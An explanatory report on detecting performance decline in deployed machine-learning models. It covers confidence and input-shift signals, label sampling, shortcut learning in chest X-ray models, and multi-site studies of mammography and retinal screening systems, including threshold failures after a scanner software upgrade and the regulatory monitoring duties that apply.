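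Input tests would have raised an alarm at both new hospitals, where maximum mean discrepancy was about 25 times its ordinary variation within the reference set. The fifth hospital's Mahalanobis distance from the reference set was about twice the fourth's. But the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital and rose slightly at the fifth.

Confidence did distinguish the two hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured it as twice the average distance between the predicted tumour probability and 0.5, so it is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the fourth hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the fifth.

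They suggest treating input shift as an early warning and a loss of confidence as a more direct sign of harm. This is sensible, but they did not test a rule that combines the two. Although they divided each new hospital's images into 20 batches, there were only two new hospitals, and any two signals have a fair chance of matching in two cases. The size of the fall in confidence also cannot be converted into an error rate. And confidence can rise when it should fall, as it did when the surgical classifier saw unfamiliar instruments.

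### Separating population change from data faults

Sometimes a system starts recording people or objects incorrectly even though they have not changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues use the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match subscribers with their listening records and entered zeros instead. The inputs can look the same in both cases, but the model's accuracy will differ.

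The researchers tried importance weighting and *optimal transport*. Importance weighting assumes that someone with a given record is as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old label, so it assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
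|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the listening records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, each did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their alternative, *counterfactual model testing*, reproduces both changes on old cases whose outcomes are known. If the system has lost the age of 60% of subscribers, the operator deletes the same share of ages from the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then weights the old subscribers to match the new population, using only fields that the fault did not affect. Running the model on these altered records estimates its current performance. Running it again without one of the faults estimates how much fixing that fault would help.

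When values were missing from the subscription data, this method's accuracy estimates were wrong by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate across the datasets. The faults were artificial, and in the main experiments the researchers assumed that the operator had already identified them. When they left some unidentified, the estimates became less accurate.

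Leest and colleagues tested the method in a simulated twelve-week deployment. In the sixth week, missing subscriber profiles affected many records, but restoring them would have helped little. The method correctly identified a change in how the system recorded payment types as the more important problem. In the eighth week, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the previous week, and the researchers could not establish why.

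### When the correct answers change

All of these estimators fail when the correct answers change but the inputs do not. In the earlier example of the shop that shortened its refund period, customers send the same questions as before, and the chatbot gives the same replies with the same confidence. ATC therefore estimates the same accuracy as before, and alternative models disagree no more than they did. The importance weights are all 1, because every question is as common as before.

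*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in a simulation with classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant. The system answers only when a reliability score is high enough, and the goal is for at least 90% of its answers to be correct. When the researchers first changed only the mix of requests, so that 30% were outside the categories the classifier knew, only 75.3% of answers were correct. Reweighting the old data with the true proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

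Next, they kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors, which reweighting could not correct. At 5% severity, setting new thresholds with fresh labels brought the share of correct answers to 91.3%, and the system answered about half of all requests. At 10%, no threshold met the standard, so the system answered nothing.

Monitoring with labels was also slow to detect small changes. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and tested for a change at 40 checkpoints, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected a change of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. These figures come from artificial changes to one dataset, so the rates would differ elsewhere.

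### What fresh labels add

Labeling a random sample of new cases gives a valid estimate of accuracy under any kind of shift, including a change in which answers are correct, but the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If a specialist checks 100 random images and finds eight errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%. With 80 errors in 1,000 images, it runs from about 6% to 10%.

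A small sample is therefore good at detecting large failures. Suppose the usual error rate is 5%, and the clinic accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm from a single test. About 30 labels give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Detecting a rise to 7.5% with the same probability requires roughly 540 labels, which would take nearly 11 weeks at 50 a week.

Showing that a system meets a standard can require even more labelled cases. Priye and colleagues calculate how many a developer needs for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the developer needs 179. Showing this for 50 groups of cases at once takes 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if the true rate in each is 9% instead of 5%.

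The sample has to be random. If staff label only the cases that look suspicious or that the model is unsure about, they will miss confident errors, which ATC also misses.

Labels can also correct an estimate made without them. Suppose ATC counts 86% of a month's images as correct. In a random sample of 200, it counts 172 as correct, but a specialist finds that the model was right on only 156. ATC's estimate is about 8 percentage points too high on the sample, and subtracting this error gives a corrected estimate of 78% for the month. If ATC and the specialist disagree about whether the model was right on 20 of the 200 images, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for an estimate from the specialist's labels alone. The clinic would need nearly twice as many labels to reach the same precision without ATC.

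## Medical images compared across hospitals and machines

Labels from one clinic show how well a model works at that clinic, but a hospital considering the same model wants to know whether the result will hold for its own patients and machines. Medical imaging is one of the easier fields for finding this out, because hospitals determine much of the input in advance and researchers have tested the same models at many sites.

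### What standardization fixes and what it leaves free

Unlike an assistant that accepts any request, a breast screening programme fixes the body part, the type of machine, the file format and the views, usually two of each breast. It also fixes the question, which is whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Images that meet the standard can still differ. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* shows mammograms from four manufacturers, which range from emphasizing sharp features to emphasizing soft ones. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven other sources of variation, including machine version, X-ray exposure and how hard the machine compresses the breast. Hospitals also differ in their patients, how common the disease is and how their doctors label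 it.

A specialist can list most of these factors before deployment, and a hospital can look many of them up. DICOM, the usual file format for medical images, stores details of the machine and the examination in each image's header.

| What can vary | Where a hospital can find it |
|---|---|
| Maker, scanner model, software version | Image header |
| Exposure and other settings | Image header |
| Age and sex of patients | Image header or patient records |
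| Prevalence of the disease | Confirmed diagnoses |
| Labelling habits | Written protocols, or cases that both hospitals label |

Researchers can then sample each factor deliberately. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a Norwegian study of 200,000 mammography examinations from eight centres. The researchers chose 100,000 from Siemens machines and 100,000 from Hologic machines, so they had plenty of images from each. They could not do the same for every combination of factors, because even five factors with four possible values each would give 1,024 combinations.

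Image records can also be wrong or incomplete. Zech and colleagues found inconsistent labels for front and side views in the X-rays from Mount Sinai and from a third source, a hospital network in Indiana, so they had to train separate neural networks to pick out the front views. About 2,800 of the 42,396 Mount Sinai images they kept had no record of whether the machine was portable.

Labelling habits are the hardest factor to check, because a patient's true condition is often unknown. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) proposes training a model at each of two hospitals and testing it at the other. Suppose hospital A labels borderline hips as arthritic and hospital B does not. A's model will then report too much arthritis by B's standard, and B's model will report too little by A's. In synthetic data and hip X-rays, different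 labelling habits produced a different pattern of errors than changes in prevalence or imaging did. The pattern can suggest a labelling difference but not prove one, since a new scanner can also change how the same hip looks to the person labelling it.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the correct answer in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. The hospital can be such a feature. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so a model that identifies which hospital an image came from can make a good guess about pneumonia.

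Zech and colleagues trained one network on images from both hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images pooled from the two hospitals, but 0.81 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.73 on NIH images alone. These single-hospital scores were about the same as those of networks trained at each hospital separately. The AUROC was 0.82 on the Indiana images, which the network had not trained on.

Much of the 0.93 AUROC could have come from recognizing the hospital. A rule based only on the hospital, which ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, reached 0.86. About 91% of the images labelled pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, and the AUROC of such a rule is the average of those two shares.

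To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets from 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. They kept overall prevalence at 5% but varied the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
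| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on pooled images from those hospitals. When prevalence was equal, it did about equally well on the pooled images and the Indiana images. The decline in its Indiana results is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. But the gap between the pooled and Indiana results was statistically significant in all four sets with unequal prevalence.

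An ordinary internal test cannot reveal this problem, because the shortcut works as well on held-out images from the same hospitals as it did in training. Scoring each hospital separately does reveal it, but only if someone thinks to do so. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model trained at Mount Sinai alone could also have learned to use the department as a shortcut.

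Removing the obvious marks would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of those regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The rush to build COVID-19 detectors in 2020 made shortcuts even more likely. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published studies took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from children. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined several recent detectors using methods for explaining a network's outputs. They found that the detectors relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease,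 and that systems that had appeared accurate failed at new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists side markers, written annotations and image borders among the features they identified.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of the disease. Comparing hospitals reveals a shortcut only if it works at some of them and fails at others. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detected tubes could score well at every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss the untreated patients who arrive in the emergency department.

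### Recent results from several sites

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later, including many that nobody noticed at the original screening. By this demanding standard, the system had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 44% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Its performance remained good at all five services.

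The system's recall rate still depended on the machine. It recommended recalling 10.9% of the 4,692 women whose images came from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of the 77,840 whose images came from an older one. A service about to buy the newer model could have learned from this that its recall rate might rise.

The researchers then ran the system in 2023 at 12 London sites belonging to two services, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its recall threshold using images from 2016. At first it recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

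The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new images. The system still ranked breasts with cancer above those without it, but scores that were unusually high in 2016 had become more common. A good AUROC at a new site is therefore evidence that the system ranks images well, but not that its threshold still works. The recall rate is available within days and requires no cancer diagnoses, but it varied considerably from week to week, so small changes are hard to detect.

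Even a study of this size provides little information about small groups. It included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, of whom about 20 would have had cancer at the overall rate of 1.7%. The system's sensitivity for this group was 5 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Of these, 260,739 had their mammograms read with AI support in routine use. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. They also made the decisions and could disregard alarms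 caused by a badly set threshold, so the study is better evidence for radiologists working with the AI than for the AI alone.

Results were worse where the images were taken differently. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) studied software developed with retinal photographs taken through dilated pupils. In India, field workers photographed people at home with handheld cameras and without dilating their pupils. Across 20 sites and 20,489 eyes, the software caught 72% of the eyes that needed a hospital visit, either because of disease or because the photographs were too poor to grade. At two of the sites it caught 91% and 95%. The share of ungradable eyes also varied, exceeding 30% at some sites.

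The researchers call this a worst case for the software, partly because the human graders saw several photographs of each eye while the software received only the view it was designed for. The body part and the question were the same as in a hospital clinic, but the pupil, the camera and the person holding it were different. All three differences were known before anyone took a photograph.

### A software upgrade at a Scottish screening service

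A machine's images can change without anyone replacing the machine. Researchers in Scotland tested Mia, a commercial AI reader, on 55,916 screening examinations from one regional service between 2016 and 2019. The service used five Hologic units of the same model. Mia's manufacturer had calibrated it on several machines, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on the model the service used.

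At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service itself had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so here too the ranking was good but the threshold was wrong. The manufacturer then used examinations from the service to choose a new threshold.

With the new threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on four units, each on a different date, although Mia itself had not changed. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the unit's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8.

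| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The upgrade is a convincing cause because the units were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the local population would not have affected each unit on the day of its upgrade. The human readers' accuracy did not fall, so their results did not show that the images had become harder for the AI.

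The manufacturer responded by setting a separate threshold for each software version. On the examinations not used for calibration, Mia would then have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers the service had found by screening. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and caught 261.

A hospital can check for this kind of change automatically, because the image header records the software version. The version number does not show how much the recall rate will change, so someone still has to run the AI on new images. Setting a threshold also requires images with cancer, and there were so few after the upgrade that the researchers supplied 35 more. At this service's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, collecting 35 would require screening more than 4,000 women.

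### How often a hospital can check for resemblance

A hospital can describe its own patients and machines, but it also needs to know which patients and machines a product was tested on. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products, from a search covering 2010 to November 2024. It found only one study for 135 of the products, and ten or more for only nine.

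Only 77 of the studies (14%) gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for a subgroup defined by sex, age or ethnicity. These studies covered 52 products. For the other 200, a hospital with many elderly patients could not use this literature to estimate how its mix of ages would affect the product's results. Neither more recent studies nor those sponsored by manufacturers were clearly more likely to report subgroup performance.

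An overall result can hide large differences between groups of patients. Walston and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, so it misses 16 of every 100 patients with the disease. If 47 of those 100 are women and all 16 missed patients are among them, the sensitivity for women is 31 out of 47, or 66%. If 14 of the 100 belong to a minority group, the product could miss all of them. These are worst cases, not estimates, but both are consistent with an average sensitivity of 84%.

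Many studies are too small to compare subgroups reliably, even if they reported results for each one. By the review's calculation, a study of tuberculosis detection needs about 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex. Of 21 datasets, 14 may be too small for such a comparison.

Information about machines is also scarce. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of products approved in Japan. Only three products, or 15%, had inserts that reported how performance differed between scanner makers. One of them, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and produced 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the maker. No insert gave results for separate hospitals.

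Walston and colleagues recommend testing products on standard benchmark datasets when local data are missing, according to the Dutch trade publication ICT&health. That would make it easier to compare subgroups, but it would not test the product on a hospital's own scanner. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a voluntary tool that would compare each patient's image with the data used to develop the product before the doctor uses the product, without requiring the manufacturer to disclose its training data. The tool would be a detector for off-distribution inputs, so it would have the same weaknesses as other such detectors.

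For now, testing the product on a hospital's own past images with known diagnoses is the more dependable option. The Scottish researchers recommend this local testing, although they expect that many centres would struggle to collect enough data or lack the expertise to adjust a threshold.

### Hospitals and images missing from past data

Studies of past images can include only hospitals that kept their images and agreed to share them. These hospitals probably have better archives and more technical staff than average. A small clinic with old equipment may therefore differ from every site in a study, and adding more sites like those already included would not make the study more representative of that clinic.

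Studies also often leave out poor and unusual images. The Scottish study excluded women whose images had to be retaken for technical reasons, women who had had a mastectomy, and examinations without the four standard views. In the Indian study, field workers who could not photograph the retina took a picture of the front of the eye instead, and the researchers discarded these pictures. Kelly and colleagues excluded 7% of women from their study of past images and 15% of cases from the live trial. There are good reasons to exclude such cases, since a product may not be designed for them. But a new clinic still has to handle them, and it may have far more of them than the study sites did.

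Some patients are absent from the data because researchers never enrolled them. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, one researcher says a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients and nearly all excluded children. He advises practices, before they buy a device, to ask the vendor which patients were excluded.

The way researchers assemble past cases can also distort a comparison. If they take women with cancer from earlier years and healthy women from later ones, and the hospital changed machines between those periods, the machine can separate the two groups as effectively as the disease does. In tests of three mammography systems, selecting cases this way could inflate the measured performance, and reversing the years could lower it.

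Past images also can't reflect changes made after they were collected. The Scottish data happened to span an upgrade, but a study that ended a year earlier might have contained only version 1.7. Researchers have to follow a product in use to learn how later changes affect its performance, as they have done with a retinal screening system.

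## A retinal screening system followed through years of use

Google's automated retinal disease assessment (ARDA) system grades retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. It has been in routine use in India since about 2019, and researchers have tested it in several countries before and since. Google developed it with more than 130,000 photographs from EyePACS, an existing image collection, and from Indian hospitals. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018, and ARDA has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the southern state of Tamil Nadu.

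For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues checked a sample of those screenings. They drew photographs at random about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, and three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each one. The final sample had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients, taken at 45 sites with three makes of camera. The sites ranged from large hospitals to diabetes clinics where no eye doctor examined the patient.

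The four grades of retinopathy are mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Proliferative retinopathy often leads to blindness without treatment. The ophthalmologists could grade 3,941 of the photographs and found severe or proliferative disease in 146 of them, or 3.7%. For these two grades together, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of the severe cases as moderate. The clinics refer everyone with moderate disease or worse, so every patient with severe disease still got a referral, including those four.

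The system missed no referrals in 146 cases, which is a good result, but by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would have failed to refer roughly 450 more.

### Comparing the results with earlier tests

Gulshan and colleagues published the first validation in 2016, using photographs from the United States and France. Brant and colleagues list its results beside those of later tests, but the tests did not all measure the same condition. "Referable" disease means moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina). "Sight-threatening" disease means severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema.

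| Patients | Condition measured | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 | Referable | 90.3% or 97.5% | 98.1% or 93.4% |
| France, 2016 | Referable | 87.0% or 96.1% | 98.5% or 93.9% |
| Thailand, 2019 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, 2019 (two groups, two models) | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 88.9% to 93.0% | 92.2% to 97.8% |
| Thailand, 2020 (two screening rounds) | Sight-threatening | 95.0%, then 90.1% | 98.0%, then 97.9% |
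| Thailand, 2022 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 2025 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| India, 2025 | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 97.0% | 96.4% |

The two figures in each 2016 row come from applying two thresholds to the same photographs. Changing the threshold alone raised sensitivity in the American test from 90.3% to 97.5%, so a difference of that size between two studies can occur without any change in the system or the patients. Severe disease is also usually easier to recognise than moderate disease, because the damage is more extensive. The 97.0% from India therefore does not show an improvement on the 90.3% from 2016.

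The results for sight-threatening disease are more comparable. Sensitivity was 95.9% in India and 91.4% in the 2022 Thai study, with similar specificity. Nothing in the table suggests that ARDA failed when it moved from test collections to working clinics. The table is less useful for detecting gradual change, because the country, the cameras and the threshold often changed along with the year.

### What happens to poor photographs

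Before ARDA grades a photograph, a separate model acts as an input gate and checks whether the quality is good enough. If it isn't, the patient gets a referral instead of a grade. Suppose a clinic's camera goes out of focus, and the share of blurred photographs rises from 10% to 30%. Without a gate, the grading model would receive all of them and would probably make more errors. A gate that detects blur would refuse more photographs, but those that reached the grading model would look much as they did before. Staff can count the extra referrals on the same day, whereas they might never discover wrong grades.

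The gate protects only against faults it can detect. It would pass a sharp photograph from a patient with an unusual eye disease, and it would pass clear photographs from a new mix of patients.

In the Indian sample, ARDA rejected 20.9% of photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists judged 13.1% ungradable. It rejected 947 photographs and graded 674 as moderate or worse. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict threshold for gradability to protect the accuracy of the grades, and that each institution could in principle change it. A looser threshold would send fewer healthy people to hospital but accept more photographs on which the grading model is unreliable.

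The gate also affects the headline sensitivity. Four errors in 146 severe cases would give 97.3%. The reported 97.0% fits four errors in about 134 cases, which suggests that ARDA did not grade around 12 of the severe cases. If so, it graded about 130 of the 146 as severe, or 89%. The other patients were referred because of a moderate grade or a poor photograph.

ARDA refused 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because cataracts are more common in old age and pupils open less fully. Clinics try dilating drops before they give up on a photograph. In 2020, Beede and colleagues described a similar problem in Thai clinics that used Google's system, which rejected photographs that nurses had taken in poor light. Patients then faced a trip to a specialist who might find nothing wrong.

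A referral only protects patients who act on it. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, followed up 64 people referred from a public clinic in Punjab by a programme using a different system. Of the 28 they reached, nine had gone for a further examination, five of them to places without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The zero miss rate in Tamil Nadu is based on referrals, so it doesn't show how many patients reached an ophthalmologist.

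### Weaknesses of the Indian study

Brant and colleagues counted only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. Photographs that divide specialists are probably harder for ARDA too, so leaving them out likely raises its score. If the graders had failed to agree on another 20 photographs that did show severe disease, and ARDA had recognised half of them, counting those photographs would have lowered its sensitivity from 97% to about 91%. The real effect may be much smaller, because the graders discussed their disagreements before anyone excluded a photograph.

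The graders also saw only the photographs, which cover 45 degrees of the retina, so neither they nor ARDA could see disease outside that area. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. Ophthalmologists at a German diabetes hospital examined every patient's eyes through dilated pupils. Among patients with usable photographs, an ophthalmologist who graded photographs taken without dilation found only 78% of those whom the examinations had identified as having more than mild retinopathy. A system that agreed perfectly with this grader would have missed the other 22%.

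Most of the Indian study's authors worked for Google or Verily, companies with an interest in a good result. The random sampling and outside graders limit that concern, but an independent team could have chosen different exclusions. Nearly all the patients came from one state, and the researchers say these patients may not represent India as a whole.

### How soon a quarterly sample would reveal a decline

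The main results combine four and a half years of photographs, so poor results in one year might not show in the average. Checking each quarter separately would avoid this, but each quarter's sample contains few severe cases. The programme samples about 400 photographs a quarter across all uses of ARDA. At the study's rate of 146 severe cases in 4,537 photographs, about 13 of those 400 would be severe. Aravind's share was nearer 250 photographs a quarter, with about eight severe cases.

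Suppose the operator investigates whenever ARDA grades two or more severe cases too low in one quarter. If its sensitivity is s and the sample contains n severe cases, the chance of an investigation is:

1 − sⁿ − n(1 − s)sⁿ⁻¹

| Severe cases in the quarter | Sensitivity still 97% | Sensitivity falls to 90% | Sensitivity falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 19% | 50% |
| 13 | 6% | 38% | 77% |

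With 13 cases a quarter, a fall to 90% would take nearly eight months to detect on average, and with eight cases it would take about 16 months. Investigating after a single error would be faster, but with 13 cases it would give a false alarm in about one quarter out of three. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 90%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator would need about 66 severe cases. That means grading roughly 2,050 photographs, or about five quarters' worth at 400 a quarter.

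False alarms for severe disease are much easier to monitor than missed cases, because most patients don't have severe disease. A quarterly sample of 400 contains around 300 gradable photographs without it, and ARDA would wrongly classify about 11 of these as severe. If that error rate doubled, to about 22 errors per sample, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change nearly 90% of the time. The refusal rate is even easier to monitor, since it requires no graders and every screening contributes to it. The quarterly sample is therefore weakest at detecting missed disease, the most dangerous kind of error.

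### Other retinal systems in ordinary clinics

Studies published in 2025 on other products reported weaker results, partly because they differed in how they counted patients whose photographs the system rejected. Poschkamp and colleagues tested IDx-DR, the first autonomous retinal system to receive US approval, on 1,716 patients without dilating their pupils. The system rejected the photographs of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 patients had missing or incomplete photographs.

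| How the study counted IDx-DR's results | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity for more than mild disease, only patients with a grade | 90.2% |
| The same, with sick patients who got no grade counted as missed | 52.7% |
| Severe cases missed if every patient without a grade gets a referral | 2 of 134 |

All three results describe the same system and the same patients. The last one resembles the zero miss rate in India because, in both, a refusal counts as a safe outcome. It also requires referring 900 of the 1,716 patients. A hospital comparing two products should check that both studies count refusals the same way.

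The second product, RetCAD, gave a score even when it flagged a photograph as poor quality. At the manufacturer's threshold, its sensitivity was 70.4% and its specificity 93.9%. A lower threshold chosen for this hospital raised the sensitivity to 93.6% but cut the specificity to 69.1%. The researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, so it may perform worse on new patients.

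Duggal and colleagues first compared three commercial systems on 250 people in northern India. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. They chose the system that did best overall, and its maker revised it before a trial at the clinic in Punjab. In the trial, it detected 78.9% of eyes with referable disease, with a specificity of 98.1%. Its image-quality check was far more lenient than ARDA's. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the system rejected only 8% of these and graded the rest, many of which had cataracts.

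The paper also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy. That figure cannot be right, because the system flagged 124 eyes while the graders found retinopathy in 189. Even if every flag had been correct, the sensitivity would have been 66%.

These studies tested other products on other patients, so they don't contradict the results for ARDA. They show that a good record for one retinal system is weak evidence about how another will perform, even on the same task.

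### What a randomized trial adds

None of these studies shows whether patients did better than they would have without the AI. A breast screening trial comes closer to showing this. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find suspicious areas.

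The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

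Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even when inputs change during the trial. If a clinic had replaced its machines in 2022, it would have used the new ones to screen women in both groups. Interval cancers also count against the AI even if nobody could see them on the original mammogram, which avoids part of the problem with grading photographs in the Indian study.

The MASAI trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, so a hospital relying on its results would still need to watch for later changes to its own machines, like the software upgrade at the Scottish screening service.

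### Legal duties to monitor, and what they leave open

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan lists the software changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each new version has to pass. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that the FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans is not legally binding.

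The European Union's binding Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring devices after they go on sale. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, subject to transitional deadlines, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. The Act also exempts some changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer documented them in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues say that it remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to need one and that the EU has no full equivalent of the American plans.

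Neither system specifies which measure should trigger action, or how much it must change. The FDA's database of adverse events does not make up for this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices on the market. It reviewed 943 adverse events and concluded that the reports were not enough to assess safety, since a shift in inputs does not count as an adverse event. A doctor can report one patient whose disease the software missed, but no single report would show that sensitivity had fallen from 97% to 90%.

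Outsiders may not even know which products to watch. Newsbeast describes a study of 1,546 medical software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers found documented AI functions in 386 of the products, but the database showed these functions for only 28.

AEGIS is a proposed procedure for turning these general duties into decisions. Each time a manufacturer retrains a model, the procedure asks two separate questions:

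1. Is the new version good enough to release? The manufacturer tests it on a fixed set of labelled cases, and set rules lead to approval, approval with extra monitoring, review by clinicians, or rejection.
2. Is the version already in use still safe? The manufacturer tests it on recent cases, and an alarm follows if its performance is too low or the inputs have changed drastically.

The two answers can differ. In one simulation with a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the new version passed while the old one triggered an alarm. In another, badly corrupted data caused the new version to be rejected and the old one to trigger an alarm, which would leave a hospital with no safe version to use.

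Afdideh and colleagues also tested the procedure's measure of input change on real patients from two hospitals. The measure is the share of 34 features that differ significantly between old and new patients. With batches of 100 patients, it was almost always higher for the second hospital's batches than for the first's, but none of the second hospital's batches reached the 0.30 threshold for extra monitoring. With batches of 500, all of them did, and there were no false alarms.

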